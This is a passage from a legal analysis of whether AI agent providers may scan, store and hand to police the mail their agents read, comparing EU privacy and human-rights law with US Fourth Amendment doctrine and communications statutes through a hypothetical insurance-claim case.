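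EU lawmakers also had to pass a temporary exemption from the directive so that messaging companies could look for child sexual abuse. No similar exemption exists for fraud, hacking or terrorism. If the directive covers agents that read delivered mail, misuse checks for those crimes would be unlawful unless both Martin and Ruth consented.

When safety checks run on a user's own phone or computer, the company needs consent to read information stored there unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Martin wants his agent to file a claim, but it is hard to argue that he has also requested a classifier to investigate him.

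### What governments may not order

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, communications and personal data. A law that limits these rights must be clear, respect their essence and be proportionate. A limit is proportionate if it helps achieve its aim, no milder measure would work as well, and the benefit justifies the intrusion.

The Court of Justice has applied this test strictly to laws that require collecting data about everyone. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that required telecom companies to keep records of all customers' communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court ruled that national laws could not require companies to keep such records on all customers, even to fight serious crime.

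In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice allowed an exception to its ban on requiring providers to keep everyone's communications records. Governments may require this during a serious and genuine threat to national security, for a limited time and with independent review. They may also have everyone's records analysed automatically in such an emergency, but a person must check each positive result before the authorities take action against anyone.

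The Court considers access to content even more serious. In *Schrems* (2015), it said that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to private life. The Court would very probably reject a law that made every AI provider store all the mail its agents read, for 30 days, in case the police needed it.

These judgments concern laws and public authorities, so they don't directly stop a company from choosing to keep the same data for its own reasons. The difference matters little to Ruth, because her letter is stored either way. The judgments are still relevant to companies, because courts interpret the GDPR in light of the Charter, and the GDPR's tests of necessity and balance cover many of the same issues.

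The DSA prohibits authorities from placing a general obligation on intermediary services to monitor what they transmit or store. The Court had already ruled in *Scarlet Extended v SABAM* (2011) that a Belgian internet provider could not be made to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music. Companies may still monitor voluntarily if other laws allow it. As with the duty to report threats, it is unclear which parts of an agent count as an intermediary service.

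In July 2022, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion on the Commission's plan to make scanning for child abuse compulsory. They warned that nearly everyone's communications could end up being scanned. They considered searches for new abuse images and for grooming disproportionate, partly because of the error rates, and wanted the searches for grooming removed from the plan. The opinion isn't binding, but it came from the authorities that enforce the GDPR.

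Lawyers for the EU's national governments went further. Meister reports that they consider scanning communications without suspicion unlawful, and that in June 2026 they also objected to a compromise that included voluntary scanning, because it still involved a general search of private communications. This suggests that making a search voluntary doesn't fully solve the legal problem if a law must first lift the ban on it.

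In February 2024, the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled in *Podchasov v. Russia* that Russia had violated the right to private life. Russian law required messaging services to store the content of users' messages for up to six months and to help the security services decrypt them. Telegram refused an order to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects, arguing that it could not do so without weakening encryption for everyone. The court found that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked weakening the protection of all users.

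The same reasoning could protect an agent that runs on a private machine that only the user has the key to, as Meta plans for Muse. A government that wanted one suspect's data could not easily justify making Meta redesign the system for everyone. But the case concerned an order from a state, so it wouldn't stop Meta from adding its own misuse classifier.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main effect on misuse monitoring |
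|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Companies and public bodies | Requires a legal basis, necessity and safeguards |
| ePrivacy Directive | Companies, through national laws | May require every correspondent's consent |
| EU Charter | EU institutions, and states applying EU law | Limits laws that order or permit general searches |
| DSA's ban on general monitoring | Authorities that give orders | Prevents compulsory monitoring of everyone |
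| European Convention on Human Rights | 46 European states | Limits orders to store or decrypt messages |

States can also violate the Convention by failing to protect people from private companies. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the Strasbourg court ruled against Romania because Romanian courts had not properly protected a man whose employer read his private messages. Among other failings, they had not checked whether the employer had warned him beforehand. Ruth might make a similar argument if her country's courts gave her no remedy against an AI provider.

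### Martin's claim under three designs

Suppose Martin's provider wants to catch people who use agents for serious fraud. It doesn't know whether his claim is honest.

In the first design, the monitoring system checks only the agent's actions. It records that the agent is sending one form and one file to an insurer that Martin has dealt with before, but it doesn't open the file. This can catch a user who files dozens of claims in different names, but it would miss a single forged letter. A measure doesn't have to catch every offender to be suitable, and it is hard to think of a milder check that would still be useful. This design is probably lawful if the provider deletes the logs after a reasonable time and tells users about them.

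In the second design, a classifier scans everything the agent reads and keeps nothing unless it flags something. It would process Ruth's letter, classify it as harmless and delete its copy. This is still an intrusion, since the GDPR covers even data that software handles for only a second. But the effect on Ruth is small if no person sees the letter and nothing about her remains.

It is uncertain whether a court would allow the scan. The provider could strengthen its case by scanning only content that the agent is about to use in a risky action, and by looking only for grave harms. It would have a weaker case for scanning fifteen years of email to catch holiday insurance fraud, which insurers already investigate. Even a well-designed scan might fail under Article 9 because of the health data, or under the ePrivacy Directive because Ruth hasn't consented. To allow it, a court would have to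 read both laws generously.

The third design keeps the instruction, the letter and the agent's actions for 30 days, and reviewers can open them after a flag. It could catch fraud spread over several weeks, but providers have published no evidence that they need the mail itself, or a full 30 days, to do this. The AEPD distinguishes between a risk, which may never happen, and a certain effect, and gives recording all of a person's communications as an example of the latter. Storing Ruth's letter would intrude on her in the same way, even if no reviewer ever opened it.

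Keeping every correspondent's mail by default is therefore probably disproportionate. Keeping Martin's instructions and a log of the agent's actions for the same 30 days would be much easier to defend, as would keeping one relevant passage after a credible flag about a serious crime.

Human review helps a provider comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, because a person makes the final decision about Martin's account. But it makes other parts of the GDPR harder to comply with, because that person reads Ruth's letter, which intrudes further on her privacy. A provider can reduce this conflict by asking Martin for an explanation before anyone opens the mail, and by showing the reviewer only the passages that caused the flag.

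### What regulators have said about agents

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published an expert report on the privacy risks of language models in April 2025. One of its examples was an assistant for travel and schedules. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued guidance on agents in February 2026. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this was the first guidance from a European data protection authority to cover agents in such detail, and it followed work by Britain's regulator.

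In its guidance, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) concludes that organizations should not allow an agent to receive unchecked emails, have unrestricted access to sensitive information and reply automatically at the same time. This reasoning comes from the Rule of Two, which Meta also applies to agents. The guidance doesn't cover private use at home, so it doesn't apply to people like Martin.

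Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, addressed users in its ten-point guide, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, which Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) dates to October 27. The AEPD tells users that providers also keep their data for security and to detect abuse, and may keep scores about them, and that they can ask to see this information. It also warns that a user's permission doesn't allow unrestricted use of other people's data, and advises users to consider whose data an account contains before they connect it.

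This is sensible advice, but it leaves much of the work to the user. The guide recommends removing names from a document before giving it to an agent, which Martin could not have done because he had forgotten the letter was there. It also advises against combining strangers' content, private data and the power to act in one task. Hennis (2026), in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, points out that a typical inbox assistant combines all three.

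Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), has more power over the largest companies because many of them have their European headquarters there. On December 4, 2026, it published the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*. Several companies had planned to train models on data that agents took from private messages, but all of them had by then promised not to. The DPC said such training seriously intrudes on both users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. It also noted that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know that the agent exists.

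The statement covers training, not misuse monitoring, though the regulator says it will continue to look at other problems with agents. It may still affect safety teams, because it makes no exception for models that detect abuse, and some providers have reserved the right to train safety classifiers on flagged or private material. A provider that trained such a classifier on Europeans' mail would have to explain why it should be treated differently from any other model.

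### Will new EU rules change this?

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act part on May 7, 2026, while the part on the GDPR and ePrivacy moved more slowly, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). National governments settled their position on the privacy rules on October 21. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can begin only after Parliament has agreed on its own position. The existing rules apply until all three institutions reach a deal.

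The governments rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which the EU's data protection authorities had also opposed. Under that definition, a provider that had removed Ruth's name from a stored letter might have argued that the letter was no longer personal data in its hands. The first draft of the governments' compromise had also dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22, and the campaign network EDRi welcomed that decision in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

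The governments want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, including some sensitive data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sees this as weakening privacy. The Commission's original text covered operating AI systems as well as developing them. If the final law keeps that wording, a provider might use it to defend a classifier that comes across health data by accident. White reports that the governments would also drop the consent requirement for accessing a device when the access is necessary to keep the device secure. That could help filters that protect Martin's phone from an attack, but not software that checks whether he is a criminal.

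The AI Act pushes providers somewhat toward monitoring. Since August 2025, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. They must also track and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as possible safeguards and mentions privacy-preserving logging.

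A company could therefore argue that it needs some misuse monitoring to meet its duties. But the Act doesn't require anyone to keep users' mail, and it leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules in force. A general duty to reduce risks is probably too vague to count as a legal obligation to store Ruth's letter. The argument also applies only to very serious harms, so it would support searching for signs of a planned biological attack much better than searching for false insurance claims. The EDPB (2026) planned to publish joint guidelines with the Commission this year on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together.

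## What does United States law allow?

An AI provider in the United States can search much more of its users' mail than European law would probably allow, as long as it searches for its own purposes. Congress has never passed a general privacy law like the GDPR. The limits come mostly from a few communications statutes and from the provider's own terms, which the Federal Trade Commission can enforce. Much stricter rules apply when the police search, or when a company searches on their behalf.

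### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable government searches. To search for evidence, police normally need a warrant, which a judge may issue if there is a "fair probability" of finding it. A private company doesn't need a warrant, so if Martin's provider scans his mailbox for fraud, he may have a complaint under his contract but not under the Constitution.

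Police can also repeat a search that a private party has made. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look at the bags without a warrant because the employees had already seen them. But in *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company had received a package of films by mistake and read only the labels, so the FBI needed a warrant to watch the films.

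A private company's search counts as a government search if the company acts as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed railroads to test some employees for drugs but didn't require it. The Supreme Court still treated these tests as government searches because the government had encouraged and endorsed them, even though the railroads had their own reasons for wanting sober employees. Ordinary regulation isn't enough to make a company an agent, so a provider that scans mail to protect its service is probably acting privately. It would probably be acting as the government's agent if the FBI asked it to search a user's mail for evidence.

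### Two men whose email was scanned

In 2013 an AOL filter stopped an email from Walter Ackerman because one of its four pictures matched the hash of a known child abuse image. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), where an analyst opened it and looked at all four pictures without a warrant. Judge Neil Gorsuch (2016), in *United States v. Ackerman*, held that this was a government search. NCMEC is incorporated privately, but up to 75% of its budget came from the federal government, and it could legally receive and examine images that would get anyone else prosecuted. He wrote that even if NCMEC wasn't part of the government, it was acting as the government's agent.

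NCMEC also went further than AOL because it opened the email, while AOL had only compared fingerprints. The email could have contained private correspondence, and nobody yet knew what the other three pictures showed. Gorsuch left open whether NCMEC could lawfully have opened only the picture that matched.

Despite the earlier ruling, the Tenth Circuit let prosecutors use the evidence against Ackerman in *United States v. Ackerman* (2020) because NCMEC had relied in good faith on the laws that set up its work. Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence to deter misconduct, and the judges saw no misconduct that exclusion would deter.

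Luke Wilson's case was closer to an AI flag that nobody has checked. In 2015 Google's software matched four of his email attachments to known images. A Google employee had once looked at matching pictures from other files, but nobody at Google or NCMEC opened Wilson's. A San Diego officer opened them without a warrant, then used descriptions of the pictures to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. Police found thousands more images on a thumb drive.

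In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Judge Marsha Berzon threw out the federal conviction. Google's report gave only a category for each picture, so the officer learned less from it than the FBI had learned from the film labels in *Walter*. Wilson also kept his right to privacy even if an employee had seen identical pictures in someone else's files. His lawyer, Devin Burstein, told Bloomberg Law that a hash match conveys far less than a picture.

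Whether police need a warrant to open matched files can depend on which court hears the case. The federal appeals court in New York took a similar view to Berzon's in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but two other federal appeals courts have allowed police to open such files without a warrant. The EFF points out that a California state court even upheld the same search of Wilson's attachments.

### What an unchecked AI flag is worth to the police

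A hash match identifies a picture that a person has already judged, whereas a classifier that flags Ruth's hospital letter as a forgery only estimates a probability for a document that no reviewer has seen. Under *Wilson*, police would need a warrant to open the letter. They might also need one in the Sixth Circuit. That court was one of those that sided with the police, but it relied on a finding that hash matching was "highly reliable", and only 8% of the classifier's flags in the earlier invented example were right.

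The same number matters when police ask for a warrant. Courts don't define "fair probability" as a percentage, but 8% is probably too low, while the 89% that a good second check achieved should be enough. A judge would need to know how often the classifier is wrong about messages like the one it flagged, and providers publish very little about that. In Wilson's case, the officer's application didn't explain how Google's screening worked, and it would not have justified a warrant without his descriptions of the pictures.

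Review by the provider's staff can weaken this protection. If a reviewer reads Ruth's letter and the provider lawfully passes it on, police can probably read the same letter without a warrant, just as federal agents could look at the bags in *Jacobsen*. If staff can't open users' mail, police may need a warrant before anyone reads it. A provider should also send no more than its reviewers have examined. If it reported one suspicious email and attached the whole mailbox, police who read the rest would repeat NCMEC's mistake in *Ackerman*.

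These rules give Ruth little protection. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, and courts have generally held that people lose their expectation of privacy in a letter once it reaches the recipient. Even if police searched Martin's account illegally, she probably couldn't stop them from using her letter against her.

### A duty to report, but not to search

A provider must report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC only once it has "actual knowledge" of an apparent violation. Since 2024 it must also report child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sex, so the duty can apply to a conversation as well as a picture. The provider must keep the reported material for a year.

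Congress has good reason to leave the search voluntary. If it required every AI provider to scan what agents read, the scans would probably count as government searches of millions of people not suspected of a crime. A defendant could then ask the court to exclude the flag and any evidence the police found because of it, which could make some abusers harder to convict.

The government would have two fairly good replies. In *Skinner*, the Supreme Court treated the drug tests as government searches but upheld them as reasonable because they protected railroad safety. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), it admitted evidence from a search under a statute later found unconstitutional, because the police had reasonably relied on the statute. Early convictions under a scanning law might survive for the same reason. But once a court had struck down the law, police and providers could no longer claim to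 be relying on it in good faith.

Informal pressure is also risky under *Skinner*. If officials persuaded a provider to look for a particular crime and worked with it on the search, a defendant could argue that the provider had become the government's agent, even if no law required it to help.

### Who may disclose a message, and who may intercept it?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 largely leaves a provider free to look at messages stored on its own service. But a provider that the act covers may not disclose their contents unless an exception applies, such as a user's consent, the protection of the provider's own property or a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Police generally need a warrant to force disclosure.

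The emergency exception lets a provider give contents to the authorities to prevent death or serious physical injury, and OpenAI's policy on urgent disclosures mirrors it. The exception never requires disclosure, so each company can set its own threshold for referrals. The planned fraud against forty pensioners wouldn't qualify because the harm, however large, would be financial. The provider could block the emails and close the account, but it would need another exception to give the contents to the police.

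The act's coverage of AI agents is unsettled. Congress wrote it for companies that carry messages or store and process data for customers. Stored and processed data can lose the act's protection if the customer has authorized the provider to access it for other purposes. In 2024 a California appeals court accepted this kind of argument against Snap and Meta, but the state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision. If the argument holds, the act may do less to stop a provider from sharing people's mail when the provider has reserved broad rights to use it.

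The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting messages, but one party's consent is normally enough, so Martin can consent without asking Ruth. Most courts apply the act only to messages in transit. As under the ePrivacy Directive, letting an agent search old mail is therefore legally safer than letting it open new messages as they arrive.

About a dozen states require everyone's consent to intercept or record at least some kinds of communication. California's Invasion of Privacy Act lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. A provider could argue that its agent is only Martin's tool, like his own tape recorder. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim over Google's AI for customer service calls. At that stage, the plaintiffs only had to allege that Google could use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models. By that reasoning,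 a provider that can train a safety classifier on Ruth's letter looks more like an eavesdropper than Martin's tool.

Other suits more directly involve people in Ruth's position. In 2013 a federal judge let people without Gmail accounts sue Google for scanning emails they had sent to Gmail users and using the contents to target advertising. She did not accept that writing to a Gmail address was enough to show consent. She later refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, partly because consent could differ from person to person. A suit filed in August 2025 accuses Otter, which makes an AI notetaker, of recording people in online meetings who had never signed up for it. *Thele v. Google*, filed that November, alleges that Google gained access to private messages without consent by turning on Gemini by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet.

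None of these cases is about misuse monitoring. The federal act exempts what a communications service does in the ordinary course of its business, so a provider would have a better defense for a security filter than for advertising. A filter for hidden instructions fits that exemption fairly well, but a search for evidence that Martin is cheating his insurer is harder to describe as part of delivering or protecting his mail.

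### Does mail stay private after an agent has read it?

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court developed this doctrine in the 1970s for bank records and dialed phone numbers. If it applied to everything an agent reads, police could get Martin's mail from the provider without violating the Constitution, though the statute might still require a warrant.

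In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit refused to apply the doctrine to the contents of email. Customers kept their expectation of privacy even though the email company could read their messages and, in some situations, had the right to. But the judges added that this might change if a company said it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" its customers' emails. Prosecutors could use the monitoring clauses in OpenAI's privacy policies to make this argument against Martin.

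NACDL's *United States v. Ackerman* (2018), a brief by civil liberties groups for Ackerman's second appeal, argues that a provider's ability to access email does not defeat the user's expectation of privacy. The trial judge had found that society would not accept Ackerman's expectation as reasonable. The appeals court avoided the question by relying on good faith.

The Supreme Court has since moved toward stronger protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police needed a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone location records, even though a phone company held them. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it extended this protection to two hours of location data from Google. Police had asked for data on every phone near a robbed credit union. They started with 19 devices, narrowed the list to nine and got three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

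The majority compared his location history to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. It also rejected the argument that he had given up his privacy by switching the feature on. It reasoned that almost everything on a phone requires some kind of opt-in, and that people don't share their data with the government "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

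This reasoning should protect a mailbox connected to an agent, but the case was about location. In *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects courts to protect data more the more users treat it as their own or the more it reveals about them. The firm considers it an open question how far the ruling extends beyond location. Before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records, according to the lawyer William Fallon.

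The government's best argument about agents is that Martin did want the provider's system to use his mail, whereas the Supreme Court said Chatrie had not "truly shared" his location, in the sense of wanting Google to see or use it. Martin could reply that he wanted software to file a claim, not employees or the police to read his sister's letter. That seems the better view, since a person who hires a secretary doesn't give up the privacy of their files.

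Legal protection for the agent's own notes is less certain. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in *Chatrie*, argued that Chatrie didn't own the facts about where he had been, even if he owned the files that recorded them. By the same logic, police could ask for a note that Ruth had surgery in March without searching her letter. Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the majority's reasoning, would ask whether the data belonged to the user. He relied partly on Google's terms, which described the data as the user's information and let Chatrie edit, export and delete it. A provider could strengthen its users' position under that approach by giving them the same rights over an agent's notes.

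In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege didn't protect documents a fraud defendant had created with Claude before sending them to his lawyers. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose data to others, including the authorities. Privilege is separate from Fourth Amendment protection, and the defendant had typed the prompts himself rather than having an agent read his data. Still, a lawyer should be careful about connecting an agent to a client's mail until courts decide whether doing so puts privilege at risk.

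*Chatrie* also left open how broad a warrant can be. Police could one day ask a provider to find every user whose agent had read an email about a certain protest, much as they asked Google for every phone near the credit union. A company whose classifiers already search everyone's mail would find it hard to say it couldn't comply. Google had ended its exposure to such requests for location history in 2025 by moving the data onto users' devices.

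### State AI laws don't require reading mail

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but none requires a company to monitor users' content. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

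These laws could still encourage monitoring indirectly. A company can only report incidents it notices, and California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. If a developer promises in its framework to look for users planning biological attacks, California can enforce that promise. But the developer decides how to keep it, and could use refusals, live classifiers or limits on the agent's actions instead of storing mail. The laws' general duties are probably too loosely connected to any particular search to make a provider a government agent.

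### How the American rules differ from Europe's

| Issue | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Provider searches fetched mail for its own reasons | Needs a legal basis and must show necessity; health data is a major obstacle | Largely allowed if its terms permit it, subject to state consent laws |
| Consent to intercept a message | Probably everyone's, if the ePrivacy rules apply | One party's under federal law; everyone's in some states |
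| Government orders a search of everyone's mail | EU law bans general monitoring duties | The search would probably need to satisfy the Fourth Amendment |
| Storing mail for 30 days | Probably disproportionate as a default | No general federal limit |
| Correspondent's remedies | Can request data, object and complain to a regulator | Depend mostly on the state |

Among US states, California has the privacy law closest to Europe's. It treats the contents of people's mail, email and texts as sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient, and it lets residents ask large companies what data they hold about them. It also makes exceptions for security and fighting fraud, which a provider could use to defend much of its misuse monitoring.

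American law focuses less than European law on whether Martin's provider needs Ruth's letter, and more on who else can get it. If Ruth and Martin lived in Ohio, where one person's consent is enough, his provider could probably scan the letter and keep it for 30 days under terms she had never seen. The police would normally need a warrant to demand it, but Ruth would have no general right to make the provider delete it.
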